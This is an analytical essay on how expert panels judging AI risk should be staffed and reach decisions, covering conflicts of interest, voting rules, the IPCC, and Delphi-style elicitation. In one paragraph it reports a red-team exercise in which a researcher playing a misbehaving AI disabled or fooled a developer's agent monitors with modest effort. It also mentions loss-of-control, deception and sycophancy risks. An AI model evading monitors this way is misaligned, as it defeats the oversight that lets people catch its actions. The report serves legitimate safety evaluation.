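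The same threat of dissent could help an AI panel. If the majority wanted to call the model safe on the basis of ten one-hour runs, a single member could threaten to embarrass them by publishing a dissent. But this works only if the dissenter can cite a standard. Courts have precedents, whereas AI panels have few agreed rules about how much testing is enough.

### Financial ties

Members may hold opposed opinions, and some might also own shares in the developer. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs and publishes their financial interests.

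In a 2006 JAMA article, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant had disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of committee members had to withdraw. They found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and how people voted. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the votes somewhat less favourable to the drug but wouldn't have reversed the outcome of any meeting.

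In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 15 years of votes by nearly 1,400 committee members. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour that members without ties had. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds of members without ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

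The two studies are compatible because a few biased votes rarely change a result. Suppose a panel has 11 members, and a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way. A member whose odds of voting in favour are 1.5 times as high has a 60% chance of doing so, and one whose odds are five times as high has an 83% chance. Two members with the weaker bias would raise the chance of a majority in favour from 50% to 55%, and two with the stronger bias would raise it to 66%. The effect is smaller when most members lean the same way, as they do on most questions.

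Counting votes could also understate the problem, because Lurie and colleagues assume that the remaining members would have voted the same way without the conflicted members, who may have persuaded some of them during the meeting. But companies probably hire experts who already like their products, so some members with ties would have voted in favour anyway.

It is unclear whether the reassuring result about members with several ties applies to AI. A drug company's competitors may be happy to see its drug rejected. AI developers compete too, but a strict testing rule would hurt many of them, so an adviser who works for four of them could still be biased against the rule. AI panels are too new to have a voting record to check for this bias.

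### Should company staff have a seat?

The EU's AI Act requires members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and to declare their interests publicly. It also gives industry representatives seats on a separate body, the Advisory Forum.

The ban makes sense for the panel because its alerts can lead to demands on a specific company. An employee of that company would be judging her own employer, and an employee of another would be judging a competitor. Even if both were fair, few people would trust the result.

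A ban on ties to providers removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an appointing body still has to ask about others. A professor may hope to work for a developer next year, or her students may already work there. A safety researcher whose grants depend on AI being dangerous also has a stake in the answer.

The argument for including company staff is that they know things outsiders don't. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents, and learned things nobody could have learned from the company's published documents. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

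*A Model of Expertise* (2001), an economics paper by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, considers a decision-maker who consults experts who know the truth but want to push the decision in their preferred direction. Consulting two experts with opposite biases is always better than consulting one, because each can correct the other's exaggerations, but adding a second expert biased in the same direction as the first never helps. By this reasoning, a panel that has already heard from one developer's employee should invite a critic next, not an employee of another developer.

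Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that an investigator who looks for evidence on both sides has little incentive to work hard if the decision-maker rewards only findings that change the decision, since evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other. Two investigators who each argue for one side don't have this problem.

Krishna and Morgan's model assumes that all the experts know the truth, and Dewatripont and Tirole's assumes that all the advocates can find evidence if they try. Both assumptions are often false for AI. A campaigner on the Advisory Forum who opposes a release may be unable to correct a misleading claim, because she hasn't seen the developer's unpublished trial runs and can't demand them. Giving the two sides equal numbers of seats would not give her access to those runs.

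A panel could also exclude company staff and negotiate access to what they know. For example, the four companies in METR's 2026 pilot provided internal models and non-public information but had no right to approve the public report. They could redact their own confidential information, and each could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR says it depends on good relationships with the companies. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

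The terms of outside reviews vary a lot, even at one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review. They say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Anthropic shared much more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later. It could still redact confidential details, but METR could tell readers whether any important finding depended on them. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

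So evaluators who depend on a company for access can still publish something it may not like. But the reviews a company allows may not be typical of those it could have had, and readers wouldn't have known if a company had quietly left the pilot. The EU panel is in a stronger position because a third of its members can authorise a request for a developer's documents, whether or not the developer wants a good relationship with the panel. With that power, a panel can exclude company staff from its votes, call them in to answer questions, and still learn most of what they know.

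### How Google's and Axon's boards ended

Members' views and interests can also cause a panel to collapse before it judges anything. In March 2019, Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and another ran a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google then dissolved the council before it had met.

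James's critics objected to her views on people's rights, not to an unusual forecast about AI, and many saw her appointment as an endorsement of those views. The experiments on dissent therefore may not support Google's decision to include a range of political opinions. Google could have asked its staff and the other members about the proposed list before publishing it. It might still have appointed her, but it would have known what reaction to expect.

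Axon's board did useful work for several years before it broke up. In 2019, it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board later spent about a year considering whether police should be allowed to try drones armed with tasers, and in 2022 a majority voted against even a limited trial. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Axon paused the project after a public outcry, but nine board members resigned anyway.

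The board had discussed the question at length and reached a clear conclusion, so a better mix of members would hardly have helped. Axon was free to ignore the advice, and the strongest response available to the board's members was to resign in public. If Axon had been required to publish a reply to the board's advice before acting against it, the members would at least have had a chance to argue their case while they were still on the board.

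## Why do panels settle for weak recommendations?

Axon's ethics board could clearly advise the company against Taser drones because it needed only a majority. If every member had needed to agree, the board would have had to find wording that supporters of a trial could also sign.

The seven-member version of the cyberattack panel has the same problem. Three members favour a delay, two favour release to vetted customers, and two would let the release go ahead with extra monitoring. Suppose each member would also accept any milder measure. If a recommendation needs three votes, the panel can recommend a delay. If it needs four or five, the strongest measure the panel can recommend is release to vetted customers, and if it needs six or seven, the panel can only recommend monitoring. The evidence and the members' opinions are the same in every case.

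### A model of how agreement weakens a statement

A simple model shows how this effect depends on the size of the panel. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real panel. Give every statement a strength between 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, and 1, for the strongest that anyone would consider. Each member accepts statements up to a personal limit, and these limits fall at random and evenly between 0 and 1. If *k* of the *n* members must agree, the strongest statement they can adopt is at the *k*-th highest limit. On average, *n* random limits divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, and *n* + 1 − *k* of those gaps lie below the *k*-th highest limit. Therefore

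average strength of the strongest statement adopted = (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1).

| Members who must agree | 9 members | 40 members | 60 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| A simple majority | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Two thirds | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| All but one | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.033 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

When a panel must agree unanimously, a panel of 40 adopts statements about a quarter as strong as a panel of nine does. The larger panel is more likely to include someone who will accept only a weak statement. Allowing one member to disagree doubles the strength of the statements adopted. Under a simple majority, panel size makes almost no difference to their strength.

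The spread of opinions can matter even more than the number of members. If the limits fall evenly across a band of width *w* around a midpoint *m*, the lowest limit averages

*m* − (*w*/2) × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

For 40 members with limits anywhere between 0 and 1, this again gives 0.024. If their limits all lie between 0.25 and 0.75, it gives 0.26, although the average limit is the same. A majority would adopt a statement of about 0.49 in both cases. So 40 people who roughly agree can make a stronger unanimous statement than nine people who don't. Following the advice to appoint members who reason differently can make the panel's average estimate more accurate, but a unanimity rule can then stop the panel from publishing that estimate.

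When 22 sceptics and concerned participants debated AI risk in 2023, their final forecasts of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 0.0001% to 55%. If they had been a panel that needed unanimity, the strongest warning they could have given is that the risk is at least 0.0001%. A simple majority of 12 could have said "at least 2%", and six of those 12 would have accepted "at least 20%". A government that wants all views on its panel could end up with members who disagree as strongly.

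The model leaves out most of what happens in a meeting. Members' limits can change, and a doubter who learns that the testers stopped every run after an hour may accept a stronger warning than she would have before. Members also bargain. Someone who cares most about children's safety might accept a blunt sentence on cyberattacks in return for one on chatbots. In the model, worried members sign any weak statement, but in practice they can refuse, which also gives them some bargaining power.

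People are also reluctant to use a veto. Blocking a text that 39 colleagues support is unpleasant, and most people will accept a sentence they would have worded differently. If only eight of the 40 members were willing to block anything, the panel would behave like a panel of eight, and the average strength would rise from 0.024 to 0.11. So the figures in the bottom row of the table are probably too low for real panels, but the direction of the effect should be right.

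### Does unanimity at least prevent false alarms?

The usual argument for unanimity is that it prevents rash decisions, but it can also keep a panel from acting on real dangers. Suppose all nine members must agree before the panel issues an alert about the cyberattack model, and each reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. If everyone votes according to their own reading, the panel raises a false alarm in about one of every 50,000 harmless cases and misses 96% of the dangerous ones.

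Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that unanimity may not prevent false alarms, because people who think carefully about the rule won't simply vote according to their own readings. Under unanimity, the vote of a member who reads the model as harmless matters only if the other eight all vote for the alert. If they do, and they are voting honestly, there are eight readings of "dangerous" against her one of "harmless". If danger and harmlessness seemed equally likely at the start, the odds are now (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 376 to 1, that the model is dangerous. She should therefore vote for the alert despite her own reading. But her colleagues can reason the same way, so a vote for the alert no longer reveals much about what anyone thinks.

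In the model's equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing strategy, members who read the evidence as "harmless" sometimes vote for the alert. The table gives the results for nine members who consider the two errors equally bad.

| Rule and behaviour | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes their own reading | almost 0% | 96% |
| Unanimity, everyone votes strategically | 20% | 48% |
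| Simple majority | 10% | 10% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity produces more false alarms and more missed dangers than a simple majority, and adding members doesn't help. With 40 members, the error rates under unanimity are 22% for false alarms and 47% for missed dangers, while both are below 1% under a simple majority.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six had to decide which of two jars they had been given, and each participant privately drew one ball that pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. Under unanimity, many participants voted against their own ball, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups "convicted the innocent" less often under unanimity than under majority rule. One person who votes honestly, or makes a mistake, can block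 a unanimous verdict. The results therefore fit the traditional view of unanimity better than the theory, at least on false convictions.

Real panels talk before they vote, so a member can ask her colleagues what they found instead of inferring it from a hypothetical vote. Some of Guarnaschelli and colleagues' groups held a non-binding straw poll first, in which most people revealed their true information. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let participants exchange messages freely under simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. The three rules led to clearly different results when participants couldn't communicate, but communication reduced the differences and improved groups' decisions under every rule.

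This is good news for panels that must decide unanimously, but it may apply less when members want different things. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (David Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) showed that unanimity supports fully honest discussion only if everyone knows that all members share the same preferences. A member who suspects that a colleague will veto any alert has a reason to leave out the one fact that supports the colleague's doubts. That condition will rarely hold for AI risk, because members can weigh a missed danger and a false alarm very differently.

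These experiments are about yes-or-no votes, so they apply best to formal alerts. Most panels spend far more time agreeing on the wording of reports, and the best evidence on that comes from climate science.

### The climate panel

The UN set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, recommends applying lessons from its process to AI. IPCC authors don't vote. They meet repeatedly to reach agreement, and if they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to numerical probabilities, or set out competing interpretations. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the research.

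In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because the panel thought scientists understood it too poorly to quantify. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that policymakers remember the numbers. A reader could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case, when it was only the top of the range that the panel could agree on how to calculate.

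The IPCC's summary did disclose the omission, warning that larger values were possible and that it could not give an upper bound. But it gave much more prominence to the part that scientists could quantify than to the part that might matter most. The IPCC handled the problem better in 2021, when it gave a likely range and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. So a panel that works by consensus can report an extreme possibility, as long as its members agree that it is possible and don't have to agree on how likely it is.

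Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, looked for a wider pattern in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They found that scientists had underestimated several effects of climate change, particularly in IPCC assessments, and that overestimates were less common. Their main explanation was the culture of science, in which researchers value restraint and find it more embarrassing to overstate a danger than to understate it. If this explanation is right, changing the decision rule would solve only part of the problem, since a cautious scientist writing alone would also understate the danger.

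The evidence for this pattern comes from individual cases, and some go the other way. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also included a far too alarming claim, later withdrawn, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Consensus can moderate only the claims that members read, and this one was deep in a long chapter, where few people had checked it.

The IPCC is also the best counterexample to the threshold model. It has 195 member governments, including several major oil exporters. If each could veto a sentence and had a random limit between 0 and 1, the strongest statement they could all accept would average 0.005. Yet in 2021 they all accepted that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. By then the evidence was overwhelming, and a government that blocked the sentence would have had to argue against the scientists in front of the other governments.

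Governments' agreement also makes the findings more useful. Bommasani notes that once governments have endorsed the summary, they aren't supposed to reopen it in later climate negotiations, which gives it what one study called a "perceived binding force". A bolder report by a few independent scientists might be more accurate, but any government could ignore it. Oppenheimer and colleagues accepted that consensus had helped establish the credibility of climate science, but argued that, with that credibility established, governments needed to hear more about the extremes.

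AI panels are at an earlier stage than the IPCC, and writers on AI have drawn different lessons from it. Bommasani thinks experts who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. He also acknowledges that a focus on consensus may play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. This drawback seems to matter more for a panel on AI risk, because it means consensus will weaken the text most where a mistake would do the most harm.

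*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed an IPCC-like body for AI. Participants liked the idea of an institution that compares many independent risk models. But they thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted low estimates, and they expected AI developers and their home countries to exert similar pressure. They also thought that broad participation gives a body legitimacy but makes agreement harder and gives people with an interest in the outcome more opportunities to obstruct.

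One of their suggestions would help a panel that can't agree on a number. Two risk models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks and still rank the same safeguard first. Members of the cyberattack panel could likewise disagree whether the chance of an attack is 5% or 40%, but agree that they would learn more from day-long test runs than from anything else the developer could do. They could then make a specific recommendation, that the developer run the test for a day before release, without settling the probability.

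### How AI panels adopt their texts

| Text | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Alert by the EU's Scientific Panel | At least 31 of 60 members |
| Request by the EU panel for a developer's information | The member in charge of the task, with the support of at least 20 of 60 members; the AI Office can refuse |
| Report by the UN panel | "Broad consensus", with no published number |
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair |

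The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members to support an alert, not just a majority of those who vote. If 12 of the 60 members are too busy to take part, 31 of the remaining 48 must be in favour, or 65% of them.

Most panel members may also be unable to see the evidence behind an alert. For each task, the European Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If the panel obtains confidential information from a developer, the regulation lets only those three see it. An alert based on that information would still need 31 votes, so at least 28 members would have to trust colleagues who may not be free to tell them everything they have read, and some will reasonably hesitate. The Commission has good reasons to protect trade secrets, but this restriction could weaken an alert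 more than the voting rule does.

For other votes, the regulation requires the panel to write its own rules, including rules for a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Because people are reluctant to object, this procedure should allow stronger texts than a meeting where everyone has to say yes. It also allows a text to pass because nobody read it, as the mistake about the glaciers shows.

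The UN panel has more freedom because its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), doesn't require a vote or a consensus. In its first report, the panel described the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. If that means 36 of the 40 members must accept a statement, the average strength in the threshold model is 0.12, five times the average under full unanimity.

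In June 2026, Yoshua Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, described the panel's writing process to the General Assembly, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members chose among seven working groups, averaging about six people each. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say, and any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. The whole panel met every week, and a smaller group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent editorial decisions. Most members had never worked together, and they had less than five months between their appointment and the deadline.

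This process probably made agreement easier than one would expect among 40 members. An economist is unlikely to dispute a sentence on protein structures that six specialists have already settled. If members mostly defer to the working groups, the number of people who must find a given sentence acceptable is closer to six than to 40. Contested sentences are the exception, because members of other groups will join the argument over them.

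The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the problem because its Chair decides and its advisory panel only comments. In the threshold model, a single decision-maker's limit averages 0.5, however many advisers there are. But the outcome then depends heavily on who the Chair is. A randomly chosen Chair has a one in five chance of having a limit below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas the median limit on a panel of 40 will almost always lie between about 0.3 and 0.7. A Chair who can write freely also has less reason to hide disagreement. According to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, the interim edition presented the experts' differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks.

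Some options fall in between. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a committee of experts write the annual report, and that a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. A council member who disagreed could then say so without weakening the main text.

### What the UN panel wrote about contested risks

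"Consensus has a cost", Ressa told the General Assembly, and the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center". The floor is what the least worried member accepts (0.024 in the threshold model) and the centre is what the middle member accepts (about 0.5), so her two descriptions leave it unclear how much the panel had to give up.

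The text makes three substantive claims, all of which a developer would object to if it had just assured its customers that its agents were under control. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", and that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also judged that current oversight can't adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents.

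But the panel left some of the most important questions unanswered. It gave no probability for a loss of control and no date by which it might happen. Its chapter on security lists loss of control among prominent risks, after bias, deception and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users). A reader could put the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in five and find no sentence in the report that contradicts either estimate.

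The panel treated economic disagreements differently, showing readers who expects what and why. It reported forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that range from less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also gave the median forecast from a large survey of experts and superforecasters, and explained that the respondents disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI and much less about how fast AI would advance.

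It could have done the same for catastrophic risk, since experts and superforecasters had published forecasts of that too. It probably left them out mainly because 40 people would have found it much harder to agree to print numbers on catastrophe, although the panel hasn't said so. There are also respectable reasons to omit such forecasts, since nobody has been able to check them and people's answers can change enormously with the wording of the question. But economists can't yet check a forecast of tenfold growth either.

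The panel is required to document disagreements as well as consensus, and it does report disagreements among other experts, such as whether AI was responsible for interference in recent elections. But it doesn't identify the points on which its own members disagreed. It states that no member has to endorse every point, so readers know there was some dissent, but they can't tell how many members doubted the passage on loss of control.

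The co-chairs' own statements hint at what the agreed text left out. The panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. In the United Nations press release, Bengio made a much larger claim, that science can't guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". Ressa said that the risks "to our species" were too high, although the report doesn't discuss human extinction. They also published a separate personal message alongside the report. But they are only two people and may well be among the more worried members, so their statements can't show what the typical member would have signed. A few of their colleagues may have thought even the agreed text was too alarming.

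A minimum that everyone accepts is more useful for some decisions than for others. Jackson and colleagues make this point about risk models, many of which cover only some of the ways things could go wrong and so give a lower bound on the total risk. Suppose the cyberattack panel agrees that the chance of danger is "at least 5%". If a delay is justified above 3%, the company knows enough to delay. But if the threshold is 10%, the agreed minimum doesn't settle the question, and a company that reads "at least 5%" as "about 5%" will release a model that most of the panel would have held back.

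### When a demand for agreement helps

A panel that insists on agreement will sometimes fail to reach it, and that failure can be useful. In *The wisdom of stalemates*, Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of up to 200 members choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each member started with an opinion based on some evidence, then repeatedly adopted the majority view among a few neighbours, usually five. Some groups became unanimous, while others reached a stalemate in which both opinions survived.

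Groups that became unanimous were right more often than groups that took a majority vote at the start. A large group became unanimous only if a large majority of its members agreed initially, and if members are usually right, a large majority is more likely to be right than a narrow one. When opinions were almost evenly split, which is when a majority vote is most likely to be wrong, the group usually gave no answer. The benefit was smaller, but remained, when 80% agreement counted as consensus.

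The effect was strongest when members shared a source that might mislead them all. The earlier example, which leaves out the network of neighbours, shows why. In it, the developer's report is right 70% of the time, and each member is right 80% of the time when the report is right and 40% when it is wrong. A panel of 61 that decides by simple majority is right in 72% of cases. If it instead needs two thirds of the votes, or 41, for either verdict, it reaches a verdict in 74% of cases and is right in 94% of those. About 98% of its deadlocks happen when the developer's report is wrong, so a deadlocked panel would have an excellent reason to ask for another evaluation, designed by somebody else.

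But the 94% leaves out the cases without a verdict, and Winklmayr and colleagues also measure accuracy only for groups that reach consensus. That makes sense if a stalemate does little harm. Their example is a school of small fish that can't agree where to look for food and stays hidden in the grass, which is safe for a while. A stalemate on an AI panel is similarly safe only if the company has to wait for the panel's verdict. If the company can release the model in the meantime, a stalemate has the same effect as a vote for release. Before choosing a demanding rule, whoever sets up a panel should decide what happens when the members don't agree.

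The panel must also be free to give no answer. The EU's Scientific Panel can decline to issue an alert, so a high threshold could filter out some of its mistakes. But the UN panel had to present a report in July. When a panel has to publish something, members who disagree will look for a weaker sentence they can all accept, and readers never learn of the stalemate.

### The rule, the mandate or the evidence?

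A panel may write a weak text because of its mandate rather than its decision rule. The UN panel's report contains no recommendation to delay or restrict any model, but the General Assembly had told the panel not to prescribe policy, so majority rule would not have produced one either. The panel's scope also excluded military uses, and the panel took this to cover the military side of chemical and biological risks.

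The panel interpreted the ban on prescriptions fairly loosely. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that agentic AI "demands action", and that a UN platform would be a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. These are effectively recommendations. Few governments would object to most of them, so the mandate and the need for agreement may both have influenced which ones the panel included.

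Thin evidence also explains some of the caution. On biological weapons, the panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise people need, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, because it would be too dangerous, so a single author with complete freedom might have written much the same sentence.

The panel's September brief was considerably blunter than its July report about how close the danger of loss of control was. The panel's membership and mandate had not changed in those two months, and it had not announced a new rule for agreeing on texts. But the breach at Hugging Face had added new evidence, so much of July's restraint was probably due to the evidence available then and not to the rule. This is only a rough test, because a short brief on one incident is easier to agree on than a report on the whole of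 AI, and the members knew each other better by September.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the cyberattack panel writes that the model "may pose cybersecurity risks" because it has seen only ten short test runs, it needs longer runs. A new voting rule would only let it make stronger claims without better evidence. If its mandate forbids recommendations, only the government that appointed it can change that. If most of its members privately put the risk at 30% and were willing to say so, the panel needs either a different decision rule or a way to publish separate estimates or a minority report alongside the agreed text.

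## Which procedures help a panel use what its members know?

A panel of 40 can include people who understand model tests, hospital computers and the habits of criminals, but 40 people can't all take part in one conversation. An appointing body could try to get both broad knowledge and real discussion by having a large panel work in small groups. How well this works depends on how the panel combines the groups' answers, and on whether members write down their views before their colleagues can influence them.

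### Splitting a large panel into groups

Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, modelled a group that divides into subgroups. Each subgroup adopts its majority's answer, and the whole group then adopts the answer most subgroups gave. They had fish schools and bird flocks in mind, but the arithmetic also applies to committees.

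Splitting a panel into small groups loses information, because a group that votes four to three passes on the same answer as one that votes seven to zero. If 49 people form seven groups of seven, a minority of 16 can win four of the groups by four votes to three and defeat the other 33.

The table shows how often a panel of 49 would be right about the cyberattack model. Where members share a developer's report, the report and the members are as reliable as in the earlier example.

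| What members rely on | One vote of all 49 | Seven groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own evidence, each right 60% of the time | 92% | 89% |
| Their own evidence and one shared report | 72% | 73% |
| Their own evidence and seven unrelated reports, each read by seven members | 97% | 94% |

Splitting a panel into groups makes it less accurate when members' mistakes are unrelated. It helps slightly when members share a report, because a split panel behaves like a smaller one, which is less likely to follow a misleading report. Kao and Couzin found that when members share a report and the groups are equal in size, the best number of groups is usually about the square root of the number of members. That number is close to the worst choice when members judge independently.

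The number of evaluation reports a panel gets matters far more than the number of groups it splits into. Seven separate reports would raise the panel's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points whether or not it split up, although a panel is unlikely to get seven whose mistakes are unrelated.

The model leaves out discussion, which is the main reason for having small groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The audience first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

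The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. The groups' answers were also less biased than the average of their members' first guesses. People's second answers to questions they hadn't discussed improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so having a second try doesn't explain the groups' advantage. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first guesses, including taking the median and following the most confident person. In a later experiment with 100 students, four groups of five again did better than the whole original crowd.

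Answers moved closer together within each group and further apart between groups, which made it useful to ask people from different groups. The average of the second answers of only five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Private second answers were also more accurate overall than the ones the groups agreed on, which suggests that a panel should let its members talk but not make them agree.

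These were general-knowledge questions, and Navajas and colleagues point out that people could easily judge whether a proposed answer was right and had no reason to vote strategically. Neither condition holds for AI risk. Nobody on the cyberattack panel can recognise the right probability in a minute, and some members may want a particular recommendation.

The UN panel's seven working groups have about six people each, close to the size that worked in Buenos Aires. But the UN groups cover different topics, whereas the groups in the experiment all answered the same questions. The panel can therefore divide the work among people who know each subject, but only one group judges each subject. Members also chose their own groups, so people with the same training may well have ended up together.

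The EU's Scientific Panel divides its work by task. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a chair and vice-chair serve for the whole term, while rapporteurs and contributors are paid for the specific tasks they work on. Paying them should reduce free-riding, since it is clear who has agreed to do the reading. But if a rapporteur and two contributors misread a developer's documents, the other 57 members may have no way of noticing. For its most important questions, either panel could have two groups answer separately and compare their answers before anyone drafts a text.

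### Estimating, talking and estimating again

Navajas and colleagues' experiment used a simple form of structured elicitation, which collects private estimates, lets people discuss the reasons, and then collects revised private estimates. The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which members usually never meet and a coordinator passes anonymous answers and reasons between them. A newer version, IDEA (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), includes a conversation. For AI risk, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it in roughly these steps:

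1. Each member studies the evidence alone and writes down an estimate and her reasons.
2. A facilitator collects the answers, and members discuss the points on which they differ most.
3. Each member privately gives a second estimate. She doesn't have to agree with the others or change her mind.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates.

In the first step of IDEA, each member usually gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident she is that the true value lies between the first two. A panel should also ask each member what she has seen that her colleagues may not have. This resembles the forced disclosure that helped groups of language models succeed in the HiddenBench tests.

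Here is how it might go when five members of the cyberattack panel estimate the probability that the model could carry out a damaging attack unaided.

| Member | First estimate | What she or he tells the others | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation specialist | 5% | The testers stopped every run after an hour | 20% |
| Penetration tester | 5% | A break-in takes most of a day | 15% |
| Head of IT | 12% | The model worked unaided for two days | 40% |
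| Misuse researcher | 8% | Criminals got little use out of the previous model | 25% |
| Superforecaster | 3% | Most past warnings of this kind were premature | 12% |
| Mean | 6.6% | | 22.4% |
| Median | 5% | | 20% |

Under the earlier 10% threshold for a delay, the panel would have released the model based on the average of the first estimates, but would recommend a delay based on the average of the second. The members still disagree, with estimates from 12% to 40%, but they now base their estimates on the same facts.

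Delphi has a fairly good record in other fields. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which it was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates, two in which it was less accurate and two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. It was not consistently more accurate than other structured procedures, so the choice among them may not matter much.

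*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (2011), by Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, reports a later experiment with less encouraging results. It gave 227 people ten factual questions and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods, although Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates. The questions didn't require anybody to share special knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well each method brings out facts that only one member knows.

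### Trials on AI risk

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA on a question close to the running example. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. Without that help, the probability was 25%. The experts saw five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimated the probability if it were the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

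The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven stayed to the end. The published estimates for the easiest exercise, which also came from seven people, show how much effect five minutes of discussion can have.

| | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 25% | 28% | 35.1% | 75% |
| After discussion | 25.5% | 28% | 27.7% | 30% |

Almost all of the change came from one person, who went from 75% to 30%. Such a large revision may mean the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding, which is one purpose of discussion in IDEA. Several experts interpreted questions differently, and the researchers excluded two people's answers from their analysis because those two had misread the question.

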